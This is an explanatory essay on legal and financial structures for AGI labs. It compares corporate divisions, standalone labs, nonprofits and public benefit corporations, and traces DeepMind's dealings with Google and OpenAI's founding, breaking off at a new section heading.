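# Organisational forms for building AGI: company division, standalone lab or nonprofit

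## The three forms and what separates them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several organisations have set out to build it, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Each has needed a legal structure that settles who employs the researchers, who owns or rents the computers, and what funders get in return for their money.

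Founders have three basic options. An in-company division, such as Google DeepMind, is a research group owned and funded by a larger company, whose executives can overrule its decisions. A standalone lab, such as Anthropic, is a separate company whose main business is AI, with its own board and investors. A nonprofit is an organisation with a charitable purpose that may earn money but may not distribute profits to owners. OpenAI began as one in 2015. The forms can also be combined, as at OpenAI, where a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, since October 2025.

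The differences that matter most later are who appoints the directors, whom the directors must serve, where money can come from, and what the lab can offer its staff. Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for the shareholders in an ordinary company and for the mission in a charity.

| | In-company division | Standalone lab | Nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the directors | The parent's shareholders elect the parent's board, and the parent picks the division's leaders | Founders and investors, in proportions they bargain over | Usually the sitting directors, who choose their own successors |
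| Whom the directors must serve | The parent company and its shareholders | The company and its shareholders, unless the charter adds a public benefit | The charitable purpose |
| Where money can come from | The parent's profits, loans and share sales | Share sales, loans, customers | Donations, grants, loans, customers |
| What staff can receive | Salary and the parent's shares | Salary and the lab's own shares | Salary and bonuses, no shares |

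A division is the simplest arrangement to run. Its researchers get a budget without having to raise money from investors, and if the parent is a listed company, they get shares they can sell on any trading day. But the parent makes the final decisions. Even if the division is a legally separate subsidiary with its own directors, the parent can normally replace them.

A standalone lab usually starts by selling shares to venture capital firms, which back young companies in the hope of a very large payoff. Control then tends to shift from the founders to the investors, as the legal scholar Gad Weiss describes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. Founders begin with control of the whole board. Each firm that leads a major funding round usually gets a seat, so the board often becomes evenly split and may end up with an investor majority. Investors commonly hold vetoes over big decisions well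 before they have a majority. Fan and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that a board controlled by investors can hire and fire senior managers, approve the budget and steer the company towards a sale.

Startups also use their shares to pay employees, who accept salaries below the market rate because the shares could become worth a great deal, with no upper limit. Venture firms depend on the same open-ended gain. Most of the startups they back fail, so a few enormous successes have to cover the losses, and a safe, modest return is of little use to them.

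### The nonprofit bargain

A nonprofit's defining rule is that it may not distribute profits to owners. It may charge for its work, finish the year with a surplus and pay its managers well, but it must put any surplus back into its purpose.

The best-known argument for working under such a rule is the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 theory of "contract failure", which Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, still treat as the leading economic theory of the form. It applies when customers can't judge what they are buying. A patient in an emergency has no time to compare hospitals, and a donor who pays for famine relief abroad never sees the food arrive. The provider could skimp without the payer finding out. An owner who can pocket the savings has a reason to do so, and that reason weakens if nobody can pocket them. The payer therefore has good reason to prefer a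 nonprofit, so the rule gives nonprofits an advantage even though it looks like a handicap.

An AGI lab seems to fit the argument well. Outsiders can't easily check how carefully a lab tests its models, and many of the people a badly built system could harm are not the lab's customers.

But some evidence counts against the theory. Hwang and Lund note that nonprofits control the brewer Carlsberg, the chocolate maker Hershey and the furniture company IKEA, whose products customers can judge for themselves. Hansmann used colleges as an example of a service that buyers struggle to assess, but college rankings have since made this easier without driving out nonprofit colleges. Hwang and Lund propose that a clear purpose can partly substitute for shareholders by giving managers direction, motivating staff and making managers less likely to run the organisation for their own benefit.

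*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes the theory's central claim, finding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits. It argues that Hansmann's followers go wrong by comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would each personally gain from cheating.

Only a narrower version of Hansmann's argument holds. The bar on distributing profits removes the owner's motive for cutting corners, but a nonprofit's leaders can still be motivated by higher salaries, more prestige, or reaching AGI first.

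Because a nonprofit can't distribute profits to owners, it has no shares to sell to investors who want a claim on its future value. It can borrow at interest or accept donations, but neither is much of a substitute for money from investors seeking a hundredfold gain. The lack of shares also makes hiring harder. A rival can offer a researcher a stake that might be worth millions, and the nonprofit has to match it in cash or appeal to the mission.

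A long-standing way round this is for the nonprofit to own or control a company that does have shares. Hwang and Lund report that Denmark has roughly 1,400 foundations of this kind and that they account for more than 70% of the value of its stock market. So the combination is well established there and can last. But it brings in outside shareholders with their own interests, and somebody has to decide what happens when these conflict with the nonprofit's purpose.

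### The public benefit corporation

A founder who wants both investors and a mission can also form a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter states a public benefit that directors must balance with shareholders' interests. Most American startups incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware's version matters most. The rules, set out in the Delaware Code's short *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, require less than the name suggests.

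The charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This has to be a good effect, or a reduction of a bad one, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders as shareholders. Almost any honest purpose would qualify, since the examples run from the artistic and religious to the scientific and technological. The company can sell shares like any other. (A nonprofit without stock may not merge with a PBC, which closes off what might otherwise be a quick route from one form to the other.)

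The directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The subchapter does not specify how much weight each should get. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test that few decisions by competent people would fail.

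The protection covers a board that delays a profitable model because it looks dangerous, and probably also one that releases the model after reading the same safety reports and concluding that the benefits outweigh the risks. Two other sections of Delaware law govern whether the company may shield directors from damages and cover their legal costs. For the purposes of those sections, a director with no conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the charter provides otherwise.

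Only shareholders with enough shares can sue to enforce the balance. The public's interest in the benefit does not give the directors a duty to members of the public. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of that 2% and shares worth at least $2 million.

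The gap between those figures is wide for large companies. In a private lab worth $10 billion, with shares of equal value, plaintiffs need a combined stake of $200 million, so in practice the founders or large investors would have to bring the case. Once the same lab lists, a $2 million stake is enough. Going public therefore makes the mission easier to defend in court, at least in principle. Shareholders who think the directors have favoured the mission too much would sue under the same section, so going public makes their suits easier too.

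Shareholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation need no such minimum holding to bring a derivative suit (one brought on the company's behalf), according to a company-law text on Open Casebook. In this respect, PBC directors are harder to sue than ordinary directors.

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, which is why critics of OpenAI's plan to restructure sent their April 2025 letter to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Nobody supervises a PBC's balancing of interests on the public's behalf. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its progress at least every two years, but its board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and the company need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

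Weiss doubts that the PBC form is needed even to protect careful directors. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it benefits shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Shareholder lawsuits over such decisions are also rare in Silicon Valley, where investors worry about their reputations among founders. This seems right for most decisions. The PBC form probably matters most in the unusual case where directors want to give up money and can't honestly claim that shareholders will ever get it back, because it gives them a legal defence that directors of an ordinary company would lack.

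PBC status allows directors to put a mission ahead of profit but does very little to make them do so. Whether they do depends on who the directors are, and therefore on who can appoint and remove them.

### Splitting votes from profits

An ordinary share carries two kinds of right. Control rights are the power to appoint directors and decide votes. Economic rights are a claim on the company's profits and on the price if someone buys it. A charter can give control rights and economic rights to different people.

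An invented lab called Tern has 100 identical shares. The founders hold 60, early investors 30 and the staff 10. Each share carries one vote and 1% of the profits. Shareholders elect the five directors by majority, so the founders choose all five.

Tern now needs a great deal of computing power, so it issues a cloud company 100 new shares that carry the same claim on profits as the old ones but no votes. The founders also worry about what they might do under pressure, so they create one special share with no claim on money but the right to elect three of the five directors. They give it to a trust whose trustees own nothing else in the company.

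| Holder | Share of profits | Votes for the two ordinary seats | Directors it can choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| Early investors | 15% | 30% | 0 |
| Staff | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| Cloud company | 50% | none | 0 |
| Trust | 0% | none | 3 |

Suppose a buyer offers $2 billion for Tern. The cloud company would receive $1 billion from the sale, but it has no vote on the board or in choosing directors. The three directors chosen by the trust, which would receive nothing, can turn the offer down.

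Both kinds of share exist in practice. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, describes a class of shares that has no economic rights but lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no share in the company's profits. Another class, held mainly by strategic business partners, has full economic rights and normally no vote. Economic rights can also be capped. In OpenAI's capped-profit company, returns above a limit were owed to the nonprofit.

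Weiss calls such designs "aligned structuring", which means deliberately dividing control and economic rights among founders, investors and others so that the company's decisions follow the public interest rather than profit. Weiss calls the outsiders who receive control "alignment stewards". A company can move control to stewards, cap returns, or adopt an unusual legal form such as the PBC. Weiss judges these measures by whether they change decisions that would otherwise have gone wrong, and whether they avoid driving away the money and talent the company needs.

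Weiss is sceptical on both counts, and Tern shows why. The cloud company has no formal say in Tern's decisions. But if Tern trains its models on that company's machines, a hint that the next batch of chips might arrive late could influence the board more than any vote. The trust's directors may give way even though their goals haven't changed, because they think a weakened Tern would be worse for the world than a compromised one. Anyone who can withhold something the lab can't do without therefore has some control over it, even without formal power.

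The stewards may also know less about the system than the founder who built it. A director with no financial stake has less reason to ignore a danger, but may be slower to spot it.

A cap on dividends does little to weaken a large technology company's motive to invest if it wants early access to a lab's models or a customer for its data centres. Weiss adds that investors with capped returns have less to gain from the distant future, so they may be less willing to give up value now for safety work whose benefits come later.

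The second half of the test, the difficulty of attracting money and talent, looks weaker for the biggest labs. Weiss allows that a few elite startups can manage with an odd structure, and Anthropic is the obvious case. Its structure did not keep investors away, as it had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The worry about informal control is harder to dismiss, because the resource a lab can't do without keeps getting more expensive.

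### What a frontier lab costs

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The main cost of making one is compute, the computing power used to train and run it. People most often quote the price of a single training run, which is far below the total cost.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for 45 leading models. They found that this cost had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and they projected runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027. A chart of later data in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023. That growth is a little slower than the earlier trend, which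 would have given closer to eighteen times. All of these figures are estimates by outsiders, with wide margins of error.

The main difference between the forms is in total spending, which includes the experiments before the final run and serving the model to customers after it. *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, a typical planning unit at this scale, costs about $38 billion to build and equip.

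The large technology companies spend even more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told investors in October 2026 to expect for the year and gets $720–740 billion. Capital spending covers long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, so the total includes non-AI items such as Amazon's warehouses. It still gives a fair idea of the budgets in which an in-company division competes for its share.

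Research staff are the other large cost. In Cottier and colleagues' breakdown of the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, staff made up between 29% and 49% of the total, counting the value of their shares. A company can cover part of this by issuing stock, whereas a nonprofit would have to pay all of it in cash.

OpenAI's first backers pledged $1 billion in donations in 2015, an unusually large sum for a research charity. That would cover about a week of the company's compute spending at its 2026 rate. No donor has offered as much as a frontier lab now needs each year, so a nonprofit that wants to train frontier models has to attach itself to a company that can sell shares, or to a parent company that has already sold them.

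A division of a large technology company never has to raise money from investors itself, but its parent increasingly does. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year.

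## DeepMind: an AGI lab inside Google

DeepMind has been an AGI lab inside a larger company since 2014, and its founders spent about half of that time trying to change the arrangement. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, started it in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use that to solve everything else.

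### Why the founders sold

DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games, according to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), an investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843 based on 25 mostly anonymous sources. It therefore did not need rescuing, but the games plan can't have looked very safe to Hassabis, who had closed an earlier game studio in 2005 after several of its games failed.

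The research would also need far more computing power than a small company could buy. DeepMind favoured reinforcement learning, in which a program starts knowing little more than the rules of a game and improves by trial and error. This takes an enormous number of attempts, and each one uses computer time. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016, needed the equivalent of thousands of years of human play.

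Google could supply money and computing power. Facebook also wanted DeepMind, and its rival bid let the founders set conditions. In January 2014, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had won and had agreed to set up a board to oversee the ethics of the technology. Hodson puts the price at $600 million, which gave Peter Thiel and the other early investors a return of 5,000%.

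Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. DeepMind would stay in London and operate separately from its new parent, and Google accepted limits on military use of the technology. A source told Hodson that the two sides also signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers had drafted. It gave the ethics board, rather than Google, control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the lab ever built any.

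On paper, Google made a major concession by paying for the whole company while agreeing in advance to give up control of the most valuable thing the company might ever make.

The difficulty was enforcing the contract. If it was between the two companies, DeepMind could enforce it only by suing its owner, which could appoint directors who would drop the case. The founders could also resign in protest or complain in public. Those threats are real, but their strength depends on how much the owner wants to keep the founders, and a contract adds little to them.

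### A safety board that met once

The public learned of the ethics board only through a leak. Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met.

It had met once, in August 2015, at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale and was one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI, so he must have looked like a natural overseer. He was already discussing a new lab with Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator. In December 2015 they and others announced OpenAI, partly to stop Google from reaching AGI alone.

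That made the board unworkable. Overseers need to know what a lab has built and what it plans to do next, and DeepMind could hardly share this with someone who was setting up a competitor. The problem extended beyond Musk, because in 2015 only a small circle of rich and well-connected people took AGI seriously enough to want to supervise it, and they were also the most likely to fund a rival. Outsiders with no such interest would have known much less about the subject.

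The board appears stronger in Hodson's reporting than in this history. In 2019 one source still described it as having solid legal backing, and another said that all three founders sat on it. Hodson's reporting and this history could both be accurate. The agreement covered AGI, which did not exist, so the board had no occasion to use its main legal power, and nobody was using the board to review the systems DeepMind was building.

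### Project Mario

After the failure at SpaceX, the founders stopped relying on an advisory body and tried to change who controlled the company, an effort they called Project Mario. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, so the book probably favours DeepMind's view of events. Lawyers and bankers worked on the separation from Google for three years, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on the book.

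In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet, with its more experimental ventures as separate companies alongside Google. DeepMind could plausibly become one of them.

Early on, the founders proposed a "3-3-3" board, with three directors from DeepMind, three from Google and three independents. Either side would have needed two of the independents to reach the five votes for a majority. Google would have kept its claim on the profits but could no longer have made decisions alone.

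In such a design, it matters a great deal who picks the independent members and their successors, and whether the owner can abolish the board. Whichever side picks the independents will tend to win close votes over time. A sole shareholder can usually rewrite a company's constitution, so a 3-3-3 board offers little protection unless the owner also gives up that right.

By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, but it never became a full contract. A term sheet summarises a deal's main terms and usually leaves both sides free to walk away until lawyers turn it into a contract.

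The main obstacle was Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015. He objected that AI was core to Google's products. This was a serious objection because it undercut the comparison with Alphabet's other ventures. Google could let a self-driving car company become independent without affecting its search engine, but if search, advertising and email were all going to run on AI, an independent DeepMind would control something Google needed.

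DeepMind's accounts gave little support at the time to Pichai's argument, which rested on what AI would become. Hodson found that the lab billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017, about a quarter of the £200 million it spent on staff. DeepMind said that its algorithms had cut the energy bill for Google's data centres by 40%, but some insiders told Hodson that such claims were exaggerated.

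The founders then prepared to leave without Google's approval and planned to fund the move with $5 billion of outside money. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion of it.

They also worked on a legal form for the independent lab, which they called a "global interest company". English law has no such category, and the actual form was a company limited by guarantee, which British charities and clubs often use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails with debts. The members normally choose the directors, and the company's constitution can require it to spend any surplus on its purpose.

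This form would have dealt with the weakness of the 3-3-3 board because, without shareholders, nobody could have bought control of the lab or used ownership to rewrite its constitution. The founders reasoned that a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to people familiar with the plans cited in The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), which covers a Wall Street Journal report.

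But a company without shares can't attract ordinary investors, so it would need a funder with other reasons to put up the money. Under the 2018 plan, Google was to provide $15 billion.

The $15 billion was generous by the standards of the time. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. At that rate, $15 billion would have covered its losses for more than twenty years, and the $5 billion for the walk-out would have covered them for between seven and eight. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 implies that $15 billion would last less than five months at that lab, and $5 billion about six weeks. An independent DeepMind would have had to return to Google or other large companies for money within a few years of ChatGPT's release, with much less control over the terms.

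The 2018 plan also collapsed. Under it, Google would have paid more than twenty times what it had paid for DeepMind and ended up owning less of the company.

### What each side could threaten

DeepMind's greatest source of leverage with Google was its staff. Many of them felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Hodson argues that Google was better off having them work for it at arm's length than losing them to Facebook or Apple. Hassabis also had an ally in Larry Page, Google's co-founder and Alphabet's chief executive until December 2019, who had once said that the whole point of building Google was to found an AI company.

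Publicity also helped. About 280 million people watched AlphaGo's 2016 match in Seoul, and DeepMind later built programs that could spot eye disease in scans and predict the shapes of proteins. These successes improved Google's reputation when it was being criticised over privacy and fake news. But DeepMind had to keep producing them, and each one made the lab more valuable to Google, which became less willing to give it up.

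Google's advantages were more durable because it owned the contracts and the intellectual property. A researcher who left with Hassabis would have had to leave behind the code and the trained systems, and perhaps start again from published papers. Hoffman and the other backers would have been investing $5 billion in a team that had no technology of its own and might be sued by one of the richest companies in the world. The 2014 review agreement was little help, since it protected only a future AGI and left Google owning everything developed before it.

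Google also controlled the lab's budget and much of what its leaders stood to earn. Part of the founders' payment from the sale depended on their staying for a set period. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had extended that period by two years. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. Hodson doubts that money would have determined whether Hassabis stayed, but other early employees may have felt differently.

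During the talks, Google's handling of DeepMind's health division suggested that an informal promise of independence gave little protection. Suleyman, who ran the division, wrote in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". An independent panel of respected figures from medicine and technology reviewed the division's work. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division. Five days later, news came that it would absorb DeepMind's, with three days' notice to the partner hospitals.

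DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, that the merger would not allow Google to use patient data in its other products, and that everyone had agreed to the change. The change was therefore not a clear breach, but the panel had no power to stop it. One member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017. Several of Hodson's sources said he left because he worried that the panel was mostly for show. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed. He thought that members' freedom to speak in public made the panel a more radical form of oversight than Bracken had expected.

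DeepMind's bargaining position had been strongest before Google bought it in January 2014, because it could still sell to Facebook. After the sale, it was asking Google to give back control that Google had already bought. The founders could threaten to leave, but every year they stayed, Google owned more of the lab's work.

In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. Google reportedly reasoned that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into the lab. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives, would now oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures and was proud to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

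### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis later concluded from all this that safety comes from being involved when the important decisions are made, not from governance structures.

The case for this position is mostly about trust. Lab leaders whom the parent trusts hear about decisions early and can influence them before anyone has taken a public position, whereas a lab that spends years negotiating its exit gives its parent a reason to keep it at a distance and build up other teams. Formal structures also fail in the way DeepMind's did, because board members have interests of their own and no contract drafted in 2014 could anticipate the hard choices of a decade later.

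Hassabis knows more about this than almost anyone, having tried the alternative for years. But his conclusion also puts his defeat in the best light. Its weakness is that whoever offers the seat can take it away. An executive who keeps losing arguments, or whose division falls behind, may be removed, whereas a director whom shareholders can't dismiss may lose an argument and still be there for the next one.

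Trust should have to pass the test that Weiss sets for governance structures, and change decisions that would otherwise have gone wrong.

### The merger with Google Brain

For the first few years, Hassabis's influence inside Google seemed to work well for him. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Perrigo, in TIME, describes the merger as a reaction to ChatGPT. The Verge's *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* (2023) reported that Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and that Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI work, became chief scientist.

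Hassabis now ran a much larger organisation than the one Project Mario was meant to make independent. None of the independence plans would have given DeepMind's founders control of Google's own researchers. Anyone who believes that whoever runs the leading lab has the most influence over how AGI turns out would consider this worth giving up independence for.

The merger also settled the old argument in Pichai's favour. AI was now core to Google's products, and DeepMind's main job became building Gemini, the family of models that runs them. Hassabis seems to have had mixed feelings. Insiders told The Information that he disliked the focus on commercial products and had thought about leaving Google before the merger, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*. He reportedly made some organisational changes afterwards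 to restore the standing of pure research. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but it fits what the founders had wanted since 2014.

The merger worked commercially for a while. Gemini 3 outperformed every rival model in late 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively "Google plus Demis counterpunched".

Then Google fell behind again. In May 2026 it presented its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and the model was still unreleased in August. By then, the best model Google had on sale ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

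Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding. One of them traced this failure to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat, while rivals concentrated on models that write software and carry out long tasks. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in these areas. If the engineer is right, Google's existing business shaped what DeepMind worked on, and DeepMind lost ground as a result. Standalone labs also misjudge the market, but they don't have a search business that could influence their priorities in this way.

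### August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running the lab. Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a chance for Hassabis to focus on the larger questions about AGI, in memos to staff that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. He became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, but did not take over Hassabis's title of chief executive.

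On the same day, Dean left to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation with Alphabet among its investors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet's shares fell by around 5%. With so much news at once, it's hard to say how much of the fall was due to Hassabis stepping down.

The title of chair could mislead, because the chair of an ordinary company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Pichai's memo gives Hassabis an advisory role "across models and research", while Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai. Hassabis gave up day-to-day authority over the people who build the models, but he still has access to the people who decide, and wrote of continuing to work closely with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters".

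Three engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. This is consistent with Hassabis's memo, which says the Gemini models had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and other leaders "for a while". Fortune (2026) reported that other engineers worried the firewall between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down.

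Google disputes this. A spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. The reply has some merit, since Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years and started its deep learning team, so the new leader came from within the lab rather than from Google's product side. But he is also chief AI architect for all of Google, which makes it harder to distinguish the lab's leadership from the parent company's.

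The assurances have also narrowed, from the "operational autonomy" DeepMind claimed in 2021 to the research autonomy Google's spokesperson claimed in 2026. Two press statements five years apart are weak evidence of a real change, but the narrower claim is more believable for a lab whose main task is to deliver Google's flagship product on schedule.

It is unclear whether Hassabis wanted to go. His memo describes the move as his own decision, and he had been spending a lot of time on outside engagements. Some employees doubted the decision was his and wondered whether Google was easing him out. Under the 3-3-3 board, Google's directors would have needed two independents to agree to replace him against his will, assuming the board chose the lab's head. Because DeepMind was a division, Pichai could replace him alone, so Hassabis's position depended on keeping Pichai's confidence.

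There is little public evidence that a seat at the table has given DeepMind's leaders influence over safety at Google. The clearest test came in April 2026, when Google let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, despite the limits on military use that the founders had obtained in 2014. According to an account in Transformer by a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, the researcher sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for stricter terms, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered. Hassabis may have argued against the contract in private, or won other arguments that were never made public. Outsiders can't tell whether private influence is working, which is a problem with relying on it. A board vote at least leaves a record that somebody might later obtain.

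Google's position in the race improved soon afterwards. On 30 September it gave its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners, ending what Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, called a long gap at the top of its range. Google opened Argon to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and released a second model on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The reorganisation can have contributed little to Argon, because Google said that it had already begun training Gemini 4 before the end of August, and Hassabis praised its progress in the memo announcing his departure. The months of delay look more like a temporary setback for a well-funded lab than proof that a division can't compete.

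### What the division gave DeepMind, and what it cost

Steady funding was the clearest benefit. DeepMind could lose £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019 without having to raise money from investors. In that period it developed AlphaFold, the protein-structure program for which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. A startup with those losses and almost no outside customers would have struggled to keep going on the same terms, and a charity would have needed a donor willing to cover the losses every year.

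The benefit lasted into the period when labs needed much larger sums. Hassabis had spent years trying to escape being part of Google, but it had become perhaps his biggest advantage. In early 2026 OpenAI was projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year and testing advertisements. Asked at Davos whether he felt pressure to introduce advertisements too, Hassabis said that DeepMind felt no pressure "to make ... knee-jerk decisions". Axios pointed out that DeepMind was the only major lab that didn't have to prepare for a stock market listing while trying to win the race.

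Google also has infrastructure and an audience that money can't quickly buy. It designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so DeepMind doesn't depend on a supplier that might favour a competitor. It can release a new model to a vast audience at once through Search and the Gemini app, which had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026. A standalone lab has to build its own audience or pay for access to someone else's.

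In return, DeepMind's founders gave up control over the lab's purpose. They had wanted to do open-ended research towards AGI and to keep the result out of the hands of any one company. Fortune (2026) reported later in August that the lab had become more tightly organised around improving and selling Gemini, and that some researchers thought this was pushing out the long-term science that had drawn academics there. Hassabis described the lab as "the AI engine room of Google".

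Google's easily sold shares also gave it less of an advantage in hiring than might be expected. Employees told Nolan that some colleagues were leaving for labs that had not yet gone public, hoping to get rich when they did. Google responded by giving some staff large retention and equity bonuses.

A final drawback for DeepMind comes from Google's strength. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well in AI without being at the frontier. That makes DeepMind's funding safer than its rivals', but it also leaves Google free to put another part of its business first, even when doing so sets back DeepMind's attempt to build AGI.

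## OpenAI from 2015 to 2019: charity, company or part of Tesla

While DeepMind's founders were trying to loosen Google's hold on their lab, a group in California founded a rival, OpenAI. Between 2015 and 2019, the group set up OpenAI as a charity, nearly replaced the charity with a company controlled by Elon Musk, refused to join Musk's car company Tesla, and ended up with a company that limited what its investors could earn.

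The founders' reasoning is unusually easy to follow because Musk later sued, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The case made many of the founders' emails public, and OpenAI published others to defend itself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles both sets in order. The record has gaps because each side picked messages that helped its case and much of the bargaining happened on the phone, but it still shows what the founders told each other at the time.

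### A lab owned by a foundation

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that he thought almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran, launch a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and the researchers would be paid like startup employees if the project worked.

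A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook. Altman thought that whoever ran the lab probably shouldn't be one of the five. The researchers would get a competitive salary and a stake in Y Combinator's startups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

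The pay scheme was the cleverest part of Altman's proposal. Researchers who will get rich from a product have a reason to play down its dangers, but Altman's researchers would get rich, if at all, from other people's companies. The scheme also made hiring easier, which is usually a problem for a charity because it has no shares to offer. The governance was cruder, because five private individuals would have decided what was good for the world, and Altman's email did not explain how anyone could replace them.

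By November Altman had changed the plan. He now proposed a Delaware nonprofit whose first directors would be himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher at Google. These three would elect two outsiders, who were meant to act as a check on them. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Sutskever was about to become the lab's research director, so Altman had apparently given up on keeping its leaders off the board.

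### Musk's ordinary company

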